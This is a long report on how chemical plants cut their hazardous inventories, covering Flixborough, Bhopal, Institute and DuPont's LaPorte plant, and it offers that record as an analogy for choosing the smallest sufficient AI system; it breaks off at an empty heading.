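# Cutting hazardous inventories in chemical plants as a model for using the smallest sufficient AI system

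## What is a hazardous inventory, and what would a smallest-sufficient AI system be?

The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes two American plants that made carbamate pesticides from MIC, a toxic chemical. In 2008 the Bayer CropScience plant at Institute, West Virginia, kept up to 200,000 pounds of MIC (about 90 tonnes) on site as a refrigerated liquid. DuPont's plant at LaPorte, Texas, stored none. Its process produced MIC as a gas mixed with water, which would soon have reacted with it, so DuPont fed the gas almost immediately into the next step and had only a small amount in the system at any time.

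Institute made several pesticides, each with its own season, and over the years its use of MIC ranged from 5,000 to 100,000 pounds a day. The MIC unit was poorly suited to frequent stops and starts, so the plant kept a reserve of about ten days' normal production, which let the MIC unit and the pesticide units run at different rates. LaPorte had no such reserve. Its MIC also contained more impurities, according to an analysis by Bayer, Institute's owner, that the National Research Council reported, and one of Institute's main products, aldicarb, needed very pure MIC.

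Since the late 1970s, many chemical engineers have argued that the surest way to limit an accident is to hold less of the dangerous material, as LaPorte did. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a choice that looks similar, between building a product on a large general-purpose model and building it on a small one that does the job and little else. Whether the chemical lesson carries over depends on which part of an AI system behaves like the liquid in Institute's tanks, and the chemical terms need to be defined carefully before anyone can look for it.

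### Hazard, risk and the worst case

A hazard is a property of a material or system that can cause harm, whether or not harm occurs. Hendershot's *Inherently Safer Design* (2004) gives examples from outside the chemical industry, such as the spinning blade of a lawn mower and the energy in a cylinder of compressed air. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Chlorine is equally toxic in a sound cylinder and a corroded one, but the corroded cylinder poses a greater risk.

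Engineers also count quantity as part of the hazard, though this is less obvious because a gram of MIC and a tonne of MIC are the same poison. Hendershot, a chemical engineer who spent 35 years at the manufacturer Rohm and Haas, wrote in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and listed process inventories, materials and operating conditions as the things a designer must change to reduce a hazard. On this view, emptying half a tank reduces the hazard itself, while fitting a better valve to a full tank reduces only the risk.

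The hazardous inventory of a site is the amount of dangerous material present at one time in its storage, vessels and pipes. Every night, the plant at Institute, West Virginia, pumped methyl isocyanate (MIC) through 2,500 feet of piping to a second tank, which normally held about 37,000 pounds. MIC was an intermediate, a substance that one step of a process makes and a later step consumes. Intermediates are the obvious place to look for reductions, because a company can often rearrange its process so that the stock never builds up. After a leak of MIC at Bhopal, India, in 1984, Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, described such stocks as "convenient but not essential to store".

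A worst-case release estimate describes the harm that would result if everything held escaped under the least favourable conditions. In the early 1990s Rhône-Poulenc, which then owned the Institute plant next to West Virginia State University, made such an estimate for 253,600 pounds of MIC in an underground tank. An hour's exposure could have threatened life up to 9 miles away and caused serious or irreversible injury up to 28 miles away.

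American law defines the worst case more narrowly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), an operator starts from the largest quantity in any single vessel or pipe and, for a toxic gas, assumes that all of it escapes in ten minutes. The standard weather is a wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, in which a cloud drifts slowly and hardly thins out. A company that replaced one large tank with four separate tanks, each a quarter of the size, would cut its legal worst-case quantity to a quarter while holding as much as before. Below, "worst case" means the release of the entire inventory in the worst weather, the broader sense used by the National Research Council.

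### "What you don't have, can't leak"

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, argued for reducing inventory in his 1977 Jubilee Lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry in Widnes, England, titled "What you don't have, can't leak". The 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works prompted the argument, according to Flavell-While's 2012 profile, *Trevor Kletz*. Designers at the time mostly took the hazards of a process as given and added equipment and rules to control them. Kletz asked whether the plant needed so much flammable or toxic material, whether a less dangerous substance would do, and whether the process had to run so hot or at such high pressure.

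Kletz's proposal was more modest than the slogan. In the 1978 version, which Hendershot quotes in CEP, he rejected any ban on large inventories. He wrote that alternative processes would take time to develop and might often prove impossible, and that good design and operation could keep a large stock under control where a plant really needed one. He complained that designers had given "no conscious thought to the size of the inventory" and had accepted whatever figure came out of the design. He wanted them to treat a low inventory as "one of our aims", and expected that in many cases they could then manage with less.

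The slogan works because it concerns the size of an accident, not its probability. Alarms and well-trained operators make a bad release less likely, but if they all fail at once, everything in the tank can still escape. A smaller inventory limits how much can escape even then. According to the National Research Council, inherently safer design can limit the worst possible off-site release more than conventional safeguards would. Kletz described the ideal as being "to use so little that it hardly matters if it all leaks out". He added that smaller inventories need smaller equipment, which costs less.

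The bound applies to one substance at one place. A factory that empties its storage tank and takes daily deliveries by lorry instead moves some of the danger onto the road. This is risk transfer, which lowers risk for one place or group and raises it for another. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American engineering body, included this possibility in the definition of inherently safer technology it produced for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2010. Under that definition, anyone choosing between designs has to consider the whole life cycle of the process and the people to whom the risk might move.

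### Four kinds of control

Inherently safer design means removing or shrinking a hazard by changing the process, instead of adding equipment or rules to control it. Engineers usually distinguish this inherent control from passive, active and procedural controls. Kletz used fire as an example. The inherent solution is to replace a flammable material with one that does not burn. Fire insulation on a vessel is a passive control because it works simply by being there, although it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on, and its valves may stick. Procedural control depends on people following instructions, as in Hendershot's example of an operator trained to shut off the feeds and fully cool a reactor if it passes 75°C.

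Hendershot said that inherent, passive, active and procedural safeguards usually rank in that order from most to least reliable, and he thought any real plant would need a mixture. The categories can overlap. Some engineers call a reactor strong enough to contain the pressure of a runaway reaction inherently safer, while others call it passive because the pressure still occurs. Hendershot thought the label did not matter as long as the design was good.

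In the early 1990s, the plant at Institute relied heavily on the other three kinds. It had double-walled underground storage, a scrubber to destroy escaping MIC, a flare tower to burn it, an emergency dump tank, leak alarms, automatic isolation valves, a water deluge system, regular hazard reviews and operator training. The owner calculated that the stock these measures were meant to contain could threaten lives 9 miles away.

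Another reason engineers say "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe" is that a design is safer only with respect to a particular hazard and compared with some alternative. In some extraction processes, carbon dioxide can replace a flammable, toxic solvent. This removes the danger of fire, but the carbon dioxide has to be at high pressure, which is also a hazard.

Designers pursue inherent safety by four strategies: they minimise the amount of hazardous material, substitute a less hazardous one, moderate the conditions in which they use it, or simplify the plant so that people make fewer mistakes. This report concerns the first, which Kletz called intensification. The related term process intensification means redesigning equipment so that the same output needs a much smaller volume of material. Hendershot extended minimising to energy. One of his examples is household hot water,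 which American health officials recommend keeping at no more than 125°F (about 52°C) because water that is too hot sends some 300 young children a day to emergency rooms. He thought any industry could use the four strategies.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the errors. Model size is the number of parameters. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. Developers usually leave the weights fixed after training. Running the trained model on new input is called inference.

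Context length is the amount of text or other input that a model can take into account at once, which might range from a few pages to a shelf of books. Anything outside the context can affect the answer only if the model learned it in training.

In distillation, a developer trains a much smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, so that the student learns to imitate the teacher. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company can monitor how people use a model it keeps on its own servers and can switch that model off, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

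### The smallest system that will do

A smallest-sufficient system is the AI system with the least capability, knowledge and input that still does a given task to a stated standard. Suppose a firm wants software to send each invoice it receives to the right department. It could connect its mailbox to a general-purpose model that can also write computer programs, discuss medicine, and read every message the firm has ever received. Or it could use a small model, trained on invoices, that sees one document at a time and can return only the name of a department. If the firm has decided that 99% accuracy is good enough, and tests show that the small model achieves it, then the small model is sufficient and the large model's extra abilities are surplus.

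A designer who wants the smallest sufficient system must first write down the task and the standard, then justify each ability, body of knowledge and source of input that goes beyond them. This reverses the usual order, in which the designer starts with the most capable model available and then adds controls, such as an output filter or a rule that staff must use it only for invoices. People tend to accept whatever capability comes with the model, as Kletz complained that they accepted whatever inventory came with a plant's design.

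The smallest sufficient inventory or AI system can still be dangerous. Hendershot pointed out in CEP that the property that makes a material hazardous is sometimes what makes it useful. Petrol has to burn, so the most a refinery can do is keep less of it in process. Some AI tasks are probably like this. A system that helps toxicologists judge which new compounds are poisonous must contain a lot of information about poisons, however small its designer makes it.

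"Smallest" is harder to define for an AI system than for a chemical inventory. The Institute plant could state its inventory in pounds, but an AI system has several quantities that a designer might cut, and cutting one may not reduce the others. The invoice firm might choose a model with few parameters and give it a context long enough for the company's entire accounts, or it might use an enormous model and show it a single page. The definition doesn't determine which of these two systems is smaller, or which could do more damage.

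Which property of an AI system corresponds to a chemical inventory? It could be the system's parameters, the compute used to train it, what it knows, or the amount of input it can take in at once. Would reducing that property also reduce the risk?

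## How did chemical plants cut their inventories after Flixborough and Bhopal?

The Flixborough works, whose explosion in 1974 prompted Kletz's lecture, clearly held too much cyclohexane, a flammable liquid much like petrol. The plant kept it at 155°C and about ten times atmospheric pressure. Process Engineering's *FLIXBOROUGH 25 years on* (2000) puts the amount at about 145 tonnes.

### Why Flixborough held so much hot liquid

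The owner, Nypro, made caprolactam, the raw material for one kind of nylon, from cyclohexanone. It originally produced the cyclohexanone from phenol. A new plant, finished in 1972 as part of an expansion from 20,000 to 70,000 tons of caprolactam a year, made the cyclohexanone by blowing air through hot cyclohexane instead. The court of inquiry into the disaster wrote in its report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), that this process "introduced a new dimension" to safety at the works, because large quantities of cyclohexane now had to circulate hot and under pressure.

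The reaction was slow, and converting more cyclohexane in each pass would have made more unwanted by-products, so the plant converted only a little at a time. Liquid flowed by gravity through a row of six reactors, each 14 inches below the one before. The liquid leaving the last reactor was still about 94% cyclohexane. Distillation columns separated the product from the rest, and pumps returned the cyclohexane to the first reactor.

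A plant that converts 6% of its cyclohexane per pass has to send nearly 17 tonnes through its reactors for every tonne that reacts. Kletz wrote that most of the material was getting a series of "free rides". It took up heat, pumping and vessel space without reacting, and he considered such processes inefficient as well as hazardous.

In March 1974 staff at Flixborough found a crack about 6 feet long in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe that had a flexible bellows at each end. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody pressure-tested the pipe before fitting it. On Saturday 1 June the connection gave way. The cyclohexane was about 75°C above its boiling point at atmospheric pressure, so it burst out as vapour and spray, and the cloud reached a flame within about half a minute. The explosion killed 28 people,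 18 of them in the control room, and damaged more than 1,800 houses.

Estimates of how much escaped differ widely. AIChE's *Flixborough Case History* gives 30 tons, Edwards (2014), in *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, gives 40 tons, and the French government's accident database, ARIA, gives 40 to 60 tonnes. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* gives only 10 to 15 tonnes. The explosion destroyed the control room and its records, so all of these figures are reconstructions. Even the highest is less than half of what the plant held.

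The badly engineered pipe was the main cause, and a better pipe would have prevented the leak. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an article in the same magazine, Murphy and Ackroyd accept this but add that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less, the liquid had been cooler, or the control room had been further away.

### Flow, time and volume

The volume of liquid in a vessel equals the flow through it multiplied by the residence time, which is the average time the liquid spends inside. If 100 cubic metres an hour flow in and stay for half an hour, the vessel holds 50 cubic metres.

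Suppose a plant has to convert 6 cubic metres of raw material an hour, and half an hour in the reactors converts 6% of what passes through. The plant needs a flow of 100 cubic metres an hour, so its reactors hold 50 cubic metres. If it could convert 12% in the same half hour, the flow would fall to 50 cubic metres an hour and the reactors would hold 25.

Usually, though, conversion goes up because the liquid stays in the reactors longer. If 12% takes a full hour, the reactors still hold 50 cubic metres, although the distillation columns, pumps and pipes handle half as much liquid and can be smaller. To shrink the reactors, the designer has to speed up the reaction. A process that reached 6% in three minutes would need only 5 cubic metres, a tenth of the original, for the same output.

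Inventory also rises with output, so it can grow without anyone deciding to hold more. A plant that makes ten times as much by the same process holds about ten times as much material, and the capacity of some hydrocarbon plants grew tenfold in the twenty years before 1975.

### Smaller reactors and columns

Many reactions seem slow only because the reactants come into contact slowly. When a plant blows air through a liquid, for example, the oxygen has to pass from the bubbles into the liquid, and smaller bubbles provide more surface area for this. Kletz mentioned mixing the reactants inside a pump as one way to improve conversion.

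Nitroglycerine production is the classic example. Glycerine and nitric acid react quickly on contact, but the old factories stirred them together slowly in large batches to keep the mixture from overheating. In a continuous reactor, small streams of the two mix rapidly and leave at once, so the factory can make as much as before with a small fraction of a batch in the vessel. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023) describes how Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle in 1867 by soaking it into an inert solid to make dynamite. This made the explosive less sensitive but did not reduce the amount.

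For a reaction that really needs a long time, Kletz suggested replacing the pot with a long thin tube. In theory, a pipe with a 5 cm bore could carry 20,000 tonnes a year, and one with a 1 cm bore could carry 1,000. A liquid as dense as water would move through the larger pipe at about a third of a metre a second, so a reaction that took half an hour would need nearly 600 metres of pipe. The pressure needed to push liquid that far may rule the design out. Kletz's working example came from brewing, where tubes up to 90 metres long and 18 cm wide carried a material he said someone had described as "thick porridge".

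The 600-metre pipe would hold just over a tonne, as would a pot with the same flow and residence time, because shape doesn't affect the calculation. The pipe's advantage is that its contents can't get out quickly. Its bore limits the leak, and an operator can stop it by closing a valve. When the temporary pipe failed at Flixborough, it left two 700 mm openings, each with nearly 200 times the area of a 5 cm pipe.

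Plants can also run the reaction in a gas, which at ordinary pressures weighs hundreds of times less than the same volume of liquid. Edwards reports a newer process that oxidises cyclohexane as a gas and holds much less of it hot and under pressure than the six reactors did.

Reactors were only part of the problem, since the recycled cyclohexane also had to be distilled. In an ordinary column, liquid trickles down through packing or over trays while vapour rises past it. Gravity limits how fast the liquid can move, so the column has to be large. The HiGee contactor, which Colin Ramshaw and his colleagues developed in the late 1970s and 1980s, spins the packing so that a centrifugal force much stronger than gravity drives the liquid. The liquid spreads into thin films and exchanges material with the vapour faster, so a compact machine can replace a tall column.

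Kletz thought this device worked well, yet by about 1991 very few were in use, even in the company that had invented it. Most of those were stripping liquids with gas or treating gases with liquid, and hardly any were distilling. He gave several reasons:

- Operating managers doubted that rotating equipment would be reliable, although it turned no faster than a centrifuge, which plants already trusted.
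- HiGee could halve the cost of distillation equipment, but that equipment was a small part of the cost of a whole project. Managers didn't want to risk a late start-up for a small saving.
- Companies had reorganised around separate businesses, and there was often no central department that could pay for a trial.

He wanted each major oil and chemical company to install one or two units for the experience, with the company as a whole covering any unexpected costs. He was sure HiGee would eventually succeed and expected it to be used first where space was short, such as on offshore platforms. AIChE's 2023 article on existing plants lists high-speed mixing, reactive distillation and improved catalysis as examples of process intensification, but not HiGee. A short list in a general article is weak evidence about sales, though it would probably include HiGee if the industry had widely adopted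 it.

A less radical invention was adopted more easily. Engineers etched passages a fraction of a millimetre wide into the plates of heat exchangers, using methods similar to those for making printed circuits. These exchangers had no moving parts to worry managers, and Kletz reported that a number were in use.

### Methyl isocyanate after Bhopal

Flixborough needed cyclohexane as a raw material, but the MIC that leaked at Bhopal was an intermediate, and the stock was not in use that night. The pesticide plant, run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, had a design similar to the Institute plant's. According to the National Research Council, it was not making MIC in December 1984 but still had a large quantity in storage. Water got into a tank and reacted with the MIC, and the heat raised the pressure until a safety valve opened. The refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare tower, which should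 have slowed the reaction or destroyed the gas, were all out of use.

More than 40 tons of MIC drifted over the poor neighbourhoods around the plant. Close to 3,800 people reportedly died almost at once, and an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 later suffered serious illness, disability or early death.

Kletz wrote around 1991 that many companies had since drastically reduced their stocks of MIC and other hazardous intermediates. According to ISHN's *CSB seeks comment on National Academy of Sciences study* (2010), John Bresland, then chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, said that companies other than the owner of the Institute plant had largely stopped using MIC and storing it in bulk. Neither gave tonnages, so the size of the cut across the industry is unclear.

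DuPont's case is better documented. Its LaPorte plant had been making the insecticide methomyl with MIC shipped from Institute. After Bhopal, restrictions on transporting MIC threatened that supply, and in 1985 DuPont began making its own. The National Research Council describes the process in outline:

1. Methylamine and carbon monoxide combine to form N-methylformamide, a liquid far less dangerous than MIC.
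2. Air oxidises the N-methylformamide over a palladium catalyst at very high temperature, which produces MIC gas and water.
3. The gas goes almost immediately into the reaction that makes the pesticide, before the water can destroy it.

The plant had only a few pounds of MIC in process at any time, which follows from multiplying flow rate by residence time. Institute normally made about 20,000 pounds a day. At that rate, a process that consumed its MIC within 15 seconds would hold about three and a half pounds, while a ten-day reserve would hold 200,000 pounds.

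DuPont seems to have had most of the chemistry before Bhopal but no reason to use it, which makes the speed of the change less surprising. The National Research Council's discussion of DuPont's process cites a patent for turning formamides into isocyanates that dates from September 1984, three months before the disaster.

Edwards describes an unnamed plant that is probably the same one. It had been bringing in MIC by tank car over 1,200 miles, and within six months of Bhopal it had a new process that never held more than a few pounds of it. Edwards says the MIC reacted with 1-naphthol, which would make the pesticide carbaryl, but according to the National Research Council's more detailed account, DuPont made methomyl and oxamyl. Edwards said in January 2014 that the plant had released no MIC since the change. That November, four workers died at LaPorte in a release of a different chemical,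 methyl mercaptan.

Some makers of fine chemicals do the same with phosgene, another very toxic intermediate. Murphy and Ackroyd write that these companies make it on site and use it up, so they avoid transporting and storing it in large quantities.

### Why Institute kept its tanks

Institute could not easily copy DuPont. Its tanks were a buffer between a MIC unit that ran best continuously and several pesticide lines that stopped often. The carbaryl reactor ran for 12 days and then shut for three so that workers could dissolve built-up solids. Aldicarb, one of the main products, was made in batches. Three of the pesticides needed MIC for only four or five months of the year. Operators had learned to vary the MIC unit's output, but only by a factor of about three.

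Suppose, as a simplified case, that the carbaryl line was using the MIC unit's entire output of 30,000 pounds a day when it shut down for cleaning. The unit could slow to 10,000 pounds a day, but over three days it would still make 30,000 pounds that had to be stored in a tank. Without the tank, the unit would have to shut down too. The National Research Council warned that a smaller stock would mean more starts and stops, and that accidents are most likely during them.

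Purity was the other difficulty. Institute's process made MIC that was 99.9% pure. Workers at another site bound the aldicarb to particles of gypsum so that farmers could spread it without raising much dust. Impurities in the MIC could spoil this coating, making the product clump and possibly produce more dust, and aldicarb is highly toxic to breathe in. DuPont's process made its worst impurities at start-up. Bayer, which owned Institute from the early 2000s, could have condensed and purified the gas, but it would then have had to store some. Making aldicarb in batches would have required some storage anyway. At LaPorte, the two pesticides could be made directly from the unpurified gas.

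Bayer told the National Research Council that the site's owners had identified 29 ways of making MIC and had examined four closely. Between 1989 and 1991 an earlier owner, Rhône-Poulenc, considered giving each of the four pesticide lines its own small MIC unit. Each line would have held less MIC, but an accident could have happened in four places instead of one, and the company decided that the complications outweighed the benefit. Any change in the MIC also required the US Environmental Protection Agency to approve the pesticides again, which could mean missing a growing season and losing customers for good. By 2010 these were old products with few years left to sell, and the existing process was the only one that required no new approval, research or equipment.

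The plant held part of its stock because of the site's layout: the methomyl line was so far from the MIC unit that the plant needed its second tank, which stood above ground. In August 1993 an explosion and fire in the methomyl unit killed one worker. The president of the neighbouring college wrote to the plant manager that he was especially concerned to read of a tank with 30,000 pounds of MIC within 250 feet of the fire, but the plant kept the tank.

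On 28 August 2008 a vessel in the methomyl unit exploded and killed two operators. The crew was restarting the unit with a new control system that engineers had not finished checking, and operators had bypassed the safety devices meant to keep methomyl out until the vessel was hot and full enough. The above-ground MIC tank was within 80 feet, according to ISHN. More than 40,000 residents were advised to stay indoors for over three hours. The plant's MIC leak monitors had been broken since May, so Bayer could not quickly tell residents whether any MIC had escaped.

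The tank held, so no disaster followed. Murphy and Ackroyd credit a shield that protected it from flying debris and water cannons that could keep it from overheating. Someone at the plant had prepared for a nearby explosion and fire. These were passive and active controls that did not move the tank.

### Three cuts of 80 percent

Accounts of the Institute plant use "an 80 percent cut" to mean different things. One is the cut in stored MIC, from a peak of 1 million pounds to a maximum of 200,000 by 2008. Before 1993 the plant also stored MIC in batches of 240,000 pounds, which the National Research Council links to DuPont and the other outside customers.

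A second cut, to production capacity, came with a $50 million modification in 1993. The National Research Council reports a reduction of more than 80 percent, to 22 million pounds a year. That implies an earlier capacity of at least 110 million pounds, far above the roughly 40 million that the plant made in its busiest years, so the reduction is a poor guide to how much MIC was in the tanks.

Bayer announced the third cut in August 2009, after the explosion. As part of a $25 million programme, it would lower the maximum stock from 200,000 pounds to 40,000 by closing the methomyl area, dropping two pesticides and controlling the remaining stock more tightly. The table compares these stock limits with the plant's average daily output over the year.

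| Period | Maximum MIC stock | Yearly output | Days of average output in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, around the late 1970s | 1,000,000 lb | over 40 million lb | 9 at most |
| 2008 | 200,000 lb | about 10 million lb | about 7 |
| Plan of August 2009 | 40,000 lb | 11.5 million lb (planned for 2010) | just over 1 |

The fall from 1 million pounds to 200,000 made the worst possible release much smaller, but it came mostly from making less MIC after outside customers such as DuPont had stopped buying it. The plant still kept about a week's supply, and the 2009 plan was the first that would have required it to run with a much smaller buffer. A stock of 40,000 pounds could only just have absorbed the three-day stop in the example above, if the tank had started nearly empty. The National Research Council found no sign that Bayer had weighed the smaller stock against the extra starts and stops.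 Head office chose the figure, and the plant only confirmed that it was feasible.

The sources are less clear about how much MIC remained after Bayer's promise. In April 2010 ISHN described the cut as a commitment. The National Research Council mostly describes it as a plan, but writes in one passage that Bayer "had reduced MIC storage levels by 80 percent" by the time a court stepped in. The plan included a new storage unit with underground tanks, and Bayer was still modifying the plant in January 2011. The safest reading is that 200,000 pounds was the limit at the time of the explosion and 40,000 pounds was the limit for the refitted plant.

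The refitted plant never started, so nobody found out whether Institute could have run safely on little more than a day's supply of MIC. In January 2011 Bayer said it would stop making MIC by the middle of 2012. In February, residents sued to keep the unit shut until federal inspections were complete, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction. On 18 March Bayer abandoned the restart because it no longer expected to be ready for that year's growing season.

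## Did smaller chemical inventories lower the risk or move it elsewhere?

If the refitted Institute plant had started up, at most 40,000 pounds of MIC could have escaped from it, a fifth of the 2008 limit. The size of the stock sets this maximum, so it could be worked out without running the plant. It is harder to tell whether the plant would have been safer, because a smaller stock can make leaks more frequent or move them elsewhere, and it doesn't reduce the danger from other substances on the site.

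### An upper bound on the worst release

The strongest argument for smaller inventories is that they can guarantee "an absolute upper bound to the magnitude of an offsite release", however badly the other safeguards fail. The National Research Council made this argument in *The Concepts of Inherently Safer Processes and Assessment* (2012), a chapter of its study of the chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia.

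The record of the plant at Institute helps explain why engineers care about the size of an inventory. The chapter on the plant's history in *Industrial Production and Use of MIC at Bayer CropScience* (2012) says that between 1989 and 1993 the plant reported 30 leaks of less than a pound, 13 of between 1 and 10 pounds, and none above 10 pounds, the level at which it had to notify the federal government. Its safeguards evidently kept small leaks from growing, but the underground tank in the owner's worst-case estimate held 253,600 pounds of MIC, more than 25,000 times as much as the largest of these leaks.

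A few years of small leaks are little evidence of how likely every safeguard is to fail together, as at Bhopal. To estimate that chance, an engineer has to guess how one failure affects another, but knowing how much could escape only requires knowing how much the tank holds. Around 1990 the owner of the Institute plant considered putting a "bubble" over the whole MIC unit to contain any leak. This would have left the full stock in place, and gas might have escaped if the bubble had cracked.

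The owner's estimate also gives a rough idea of what a smaller tank would have achieved. In that estimate, the threat to life extends 9 miles, to where the air would have held 5 parts per million of MIC. The risk of serious injury extends 28 miles, to where the air would have held 0.5 parts per million. That was the longest serious-injury distance for any chemical in the valley.

In the same weather, the concentration at any point downwind is roughly proportional to the amount released. Releasing a tenth of the stock would therefore have produced about 0.5 parts per million at 9 miles, instead of 5. The outer limit of serious injury would have been about 9 miles away instead of 28, and the area inside it about 250 square miles instead of nearly 2,500. These figures are approximate because MIC vapour is heavier than air and stays near the ground at first.

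A smaller danger zone also makes an emergency easier to manage because it contains fewer people and usually fewer schools, hospitals, nursing homes and jails, which are the hardest places to evacuate. People right beside the plant benefit least, because a release one-tenth the size can still be lethal at the fence. West Virginia State University, with about 3,100 students, is next to the Institute site.

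The upper bound holds only if the stock cannot grow. The Center for Chemical Process Safety requires an inherent reduction to be "permanent and inseparable" from the process. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposal to amend its accident rules, classes a policy of filling a tank below its capacity as a procedural measure. If Institute had kept 40,000 pounds of MIC in tanks built for 200,000, the lower figure would have depended on people following a rule. The 40,000 pounds would have been a firm bound only if the new tanks could hold no more.

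### Risk on the road

The National Research Council gives an example of risk transfer at a factory that buys in a hazardous chemical. If the factory replaces its storage tank with one too small to take a full rail tank car, it may have to switch to lorries, which hold roughly a tenth as much. It then needs about ten deliveries where it used to need one. Each delivery is another journey, and someone has to connect a hose, transfer the chemical and disconnect the hose each time.

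A leak on the road is also harder to deal with. A chemical plant usually has leak detectors, and its staff handle only a few substances and know them well. A lorry can crash anywhere, and the public hazardous-materials team that responds may know little about the chemical on board if hundreds pass through its area. The change could therefore move the danger from a town that has prepared for it to one that hasn't.

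DuPont's solution at LaPorte avoided this problem because it removed the deliveries of MIC as well as the tank. This is much better than a smaller tank with more frequent deliveries, although both reduce the amount stored.

### How much more often can a smaller stock leak?

A simple formula shows when a smaller stock lowers the total risk. Suppose every leak empties the vessel, and the harm it does grows with the quantity released, Q, raised to some power a:

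harm per leak = c × Q^a

Here c stands for everything else that matters, such as how poisonous the substance is and how many people live nearby. If a is 1, doubling the quantity doubles the harm. If a is 2, doubling the quantity makes the harm four times as great, and if a is 0.5 it takes four times the quantity to double the harm. If the plant has f leaks a year on average, then:

expected harm per year = f × c × Q^a

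Suppose the plant cuts its stock to a tenth, and the extra deliveries or restarts make leaks m times as frequent. The expected harm becomes m × f × c × (Q/10)^a, or m/10^a times the old figure. Expected harm stays the same when m equals 10^a.

In an invented example, a plant holds 100 tonnes of a chemical and loses all of it once in 1,000 years on average. Each such leak kills 100 people, so the plant's expected deaths are 0.1 a year. The plant then cuts its stock to 10 tonnes, but leaks become four times as frequent. Suppose deaths per leak are proportional to the amount released raised to the power a. If a is 1, each leak now kills 10 people and expected deaths fall to 0.04 a year. If a is 0.5, each leak kills about 32 people and expected deaths rise to about 0.13 a year. The worst accident is much smaller in both cases, but in the second more people die on average.

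A company might divide its stock equally among n sites instead of cutting it. If each site leaks as often as the original did, there are n times as many leaks, each of quantity Q/n. The expected harm is then n × f × c × (Q/n)^a, which is the original expected harm multiplied by n^(1−a).

Dividing the 100 tonnes among four sites puts 25 tonnes at each. If a is 1, a leak kills 25 people instead of 100 but happens four times as often, so the expected toll is still 0.1 deaths a year. If a is 0.5, a leak kills 50 people and the expected toll doubles. If a is 1.5, a leak kills about 12 people and the expected toll halves.

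| Value of a | How many times as frequent leaks can become before a tenfold cut stops lowering expected harm | Expected harm after dividing the stock among four sites (before = 1) | Harm from the worst single leak after dividing it (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The value of a therefore matters a great deal. The Institute estimate suggests a value close to 1, because a tenfold cut in the release would have shrunk the area of serious injury about tenfold. If people were spread evenly across that area, the number at risk would also have fallen about tenfold.

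People are not spread evenly around a plant. If most of them live right beside it, even a modest leak reaches them and a larger one adds few more victims, so a is below 1. If the nearest town is several miles away, a small leak may hurt nobody outside the fence while a large one reaches the whole town, so a is well above 1 over that range. A very large release can also raise a by filling the hospitals, so that people die who would have survived a smaller accident.

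When a equals 1, making ten times as many trips by lorry exactly offsets carrying a tenth as much on each. Whether lorries or rail cars are riskier in transit then depends on how likely each is to leak per trip and how many people live along each route. The plant's neighbours still benefit from the smaller tank.

Bayer planned to cut the inventory at Institute fivefold, so with a equal to 1, the risk would have stayed the same if large leaks had become five times as frequent. A great many dangerous starts and stops would have been needed to cancel the gain, but nobody can be sure without an estimate, and Bayer seems not to have made one.

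The formula for dividing a stock assumes that the sites fail independently. Four tanks side by side can burn in the same fire, making the worst accident as bad as it would be with one large tank. Even tanks some distance apart may lose power together or flood in the same storm. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*, a law firm's briefing, reports an EPA figure that natural hazards played a part in only about 3% of reportable accidents. Shared causes of that kind seem rare, but they would matter most in the largest accidents.

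People also care about more than expected harm. When a equals 1, dividing the stock among four sites leaves the average toll unchanged but cuts the toll of the worst single accident to a quarter. Many people would prefer that, which I think is reasonable if one enormous accident could destroy a town. But the people near the three new sites previously had no such risk.

### One hazard at a time

On 15 November 2014, DuPont's LaPorte plant released about 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas, and four of its workers died. The plant had stored no MIC since the 1980s, but it used methyl mercaptan as a raw material for methomyl, one of the pesticides for which it had redesigned its MIC supply. That redesign did not limit the methyl mercaptan used to make methomyl.

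Something similar had happened at Union Carbide's plant at Institute. After Bhopal, the company shut the plant's MIC unit for several months and spent $5 million on safety equipment. In August 1985 the plant released 4,000 pounds of a mixture of two other chemicals, aldicarb oxime and methylene chloride. Nobody died, but 136 people went to hospital, and 29 of them stayed for a day or more. Union Carbide had added safeguards instead of cutting the stock, but in both cases the company had concentrated on MIC, the chemical released at Bhopal.

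The two accidents show why engineers call a design safer only with respect to a named hazard. Neither is an argument against minimising inventories. DuPont might well have saved lives if it had also kept much less methyl mercaptan.

A single scale for adding up different hazards would help, and researchers have proposed many. The National Research Council lists more than thirty papers on the subject from 2002 to 2010 alone, but it found no consensus on any of the scales, and industry had mostly not used them. To produce one score, the inventor of an index has to decide how much weight to give a fire relative to a toxic leak, often without giving a clear reason. Dow Chemical's two well-established indexes avoid this problem by scoring fire and explosion separately from toxic releases.

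### Threshold quantities

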